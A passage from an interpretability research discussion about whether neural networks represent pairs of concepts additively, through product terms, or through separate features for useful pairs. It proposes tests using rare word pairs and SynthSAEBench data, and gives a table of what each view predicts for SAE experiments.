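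A contrast that follows the product still wouldn't rule out a pair feature, because that feature's value could also be a product. SynthSAEBench includes such features because a specific concept should become stronger along with its parent. The test should therefore use concepts that can vary independently, unlike "dog" and "golden retriever".

Testing new pairs helps resolve this ambiguity. Researchers can measure the contrast for many common pairs and fit one short vector per concept to reproduce these contrasts. They can then use the vectors to predict the contrast for a pair that hardly ever occurs, such as "surprise" and "stapler", and check whether the measured contrast points the same way. For models with public training text, such as Pythia, they can count how often the two words appear together. A network that has separate features only for useful pairs is unlikely to have one for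 a pair this rare.

### What each view predicts

The predictions in the table assume the method has detected products in the artificial data. "Extra gain" means the gain from interactions beyond the gain on additive data.

| Result | Additive view, with no feature for the pair | Dual encoding with product terms | Separate features for useful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting the decoder or adding a second linear map lowers the error | possible | possible | possible |
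| Interaction terms bring an extra gain | no | yes | yes, if the SAE lacks units for the pairs |
| Shuffling the pairs removes the extra gain | nothing to remove | yes | yes |
| A wider SAE of equal size does as well | yes | no, if there are many interacting pairs | yes, if it has room for the useful pairs |
| The extra gain extends to unseen pairs | no | yes | no |
| The four-way contrast leaves the plane of the two concepts | no | yes, for most pairs | only for pairs with a feature |
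| Contrast when both concepts are at half strength | zero | a quarter of the full contrast | depends on the feature |
| Other pairs predict the contrast of a new pair | no contrast to predict | yes | no |

Most of the improvement that Claflin measured in his sequential experiment falls in the first row, which can't support any of the views. His results and those of Koromilas and colleagues are also relevant to the second row, but both used ordinary SAEs as the baseline rather than the gain that interaction terms bring on additive data.

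The two rows about new pairs best distinguish dual encoding from features for useful pairs, but they can't rule out a network that has a feature for *every* pair, as the random circuits of Hänni and colleagues would allow. If each of those features also had the product as its value and a direction built from shared parts, the additive and dual-encoding equations would describe the same activations. No experiment on the activations could then distinguish them, although the description with product terms would be much shorter.
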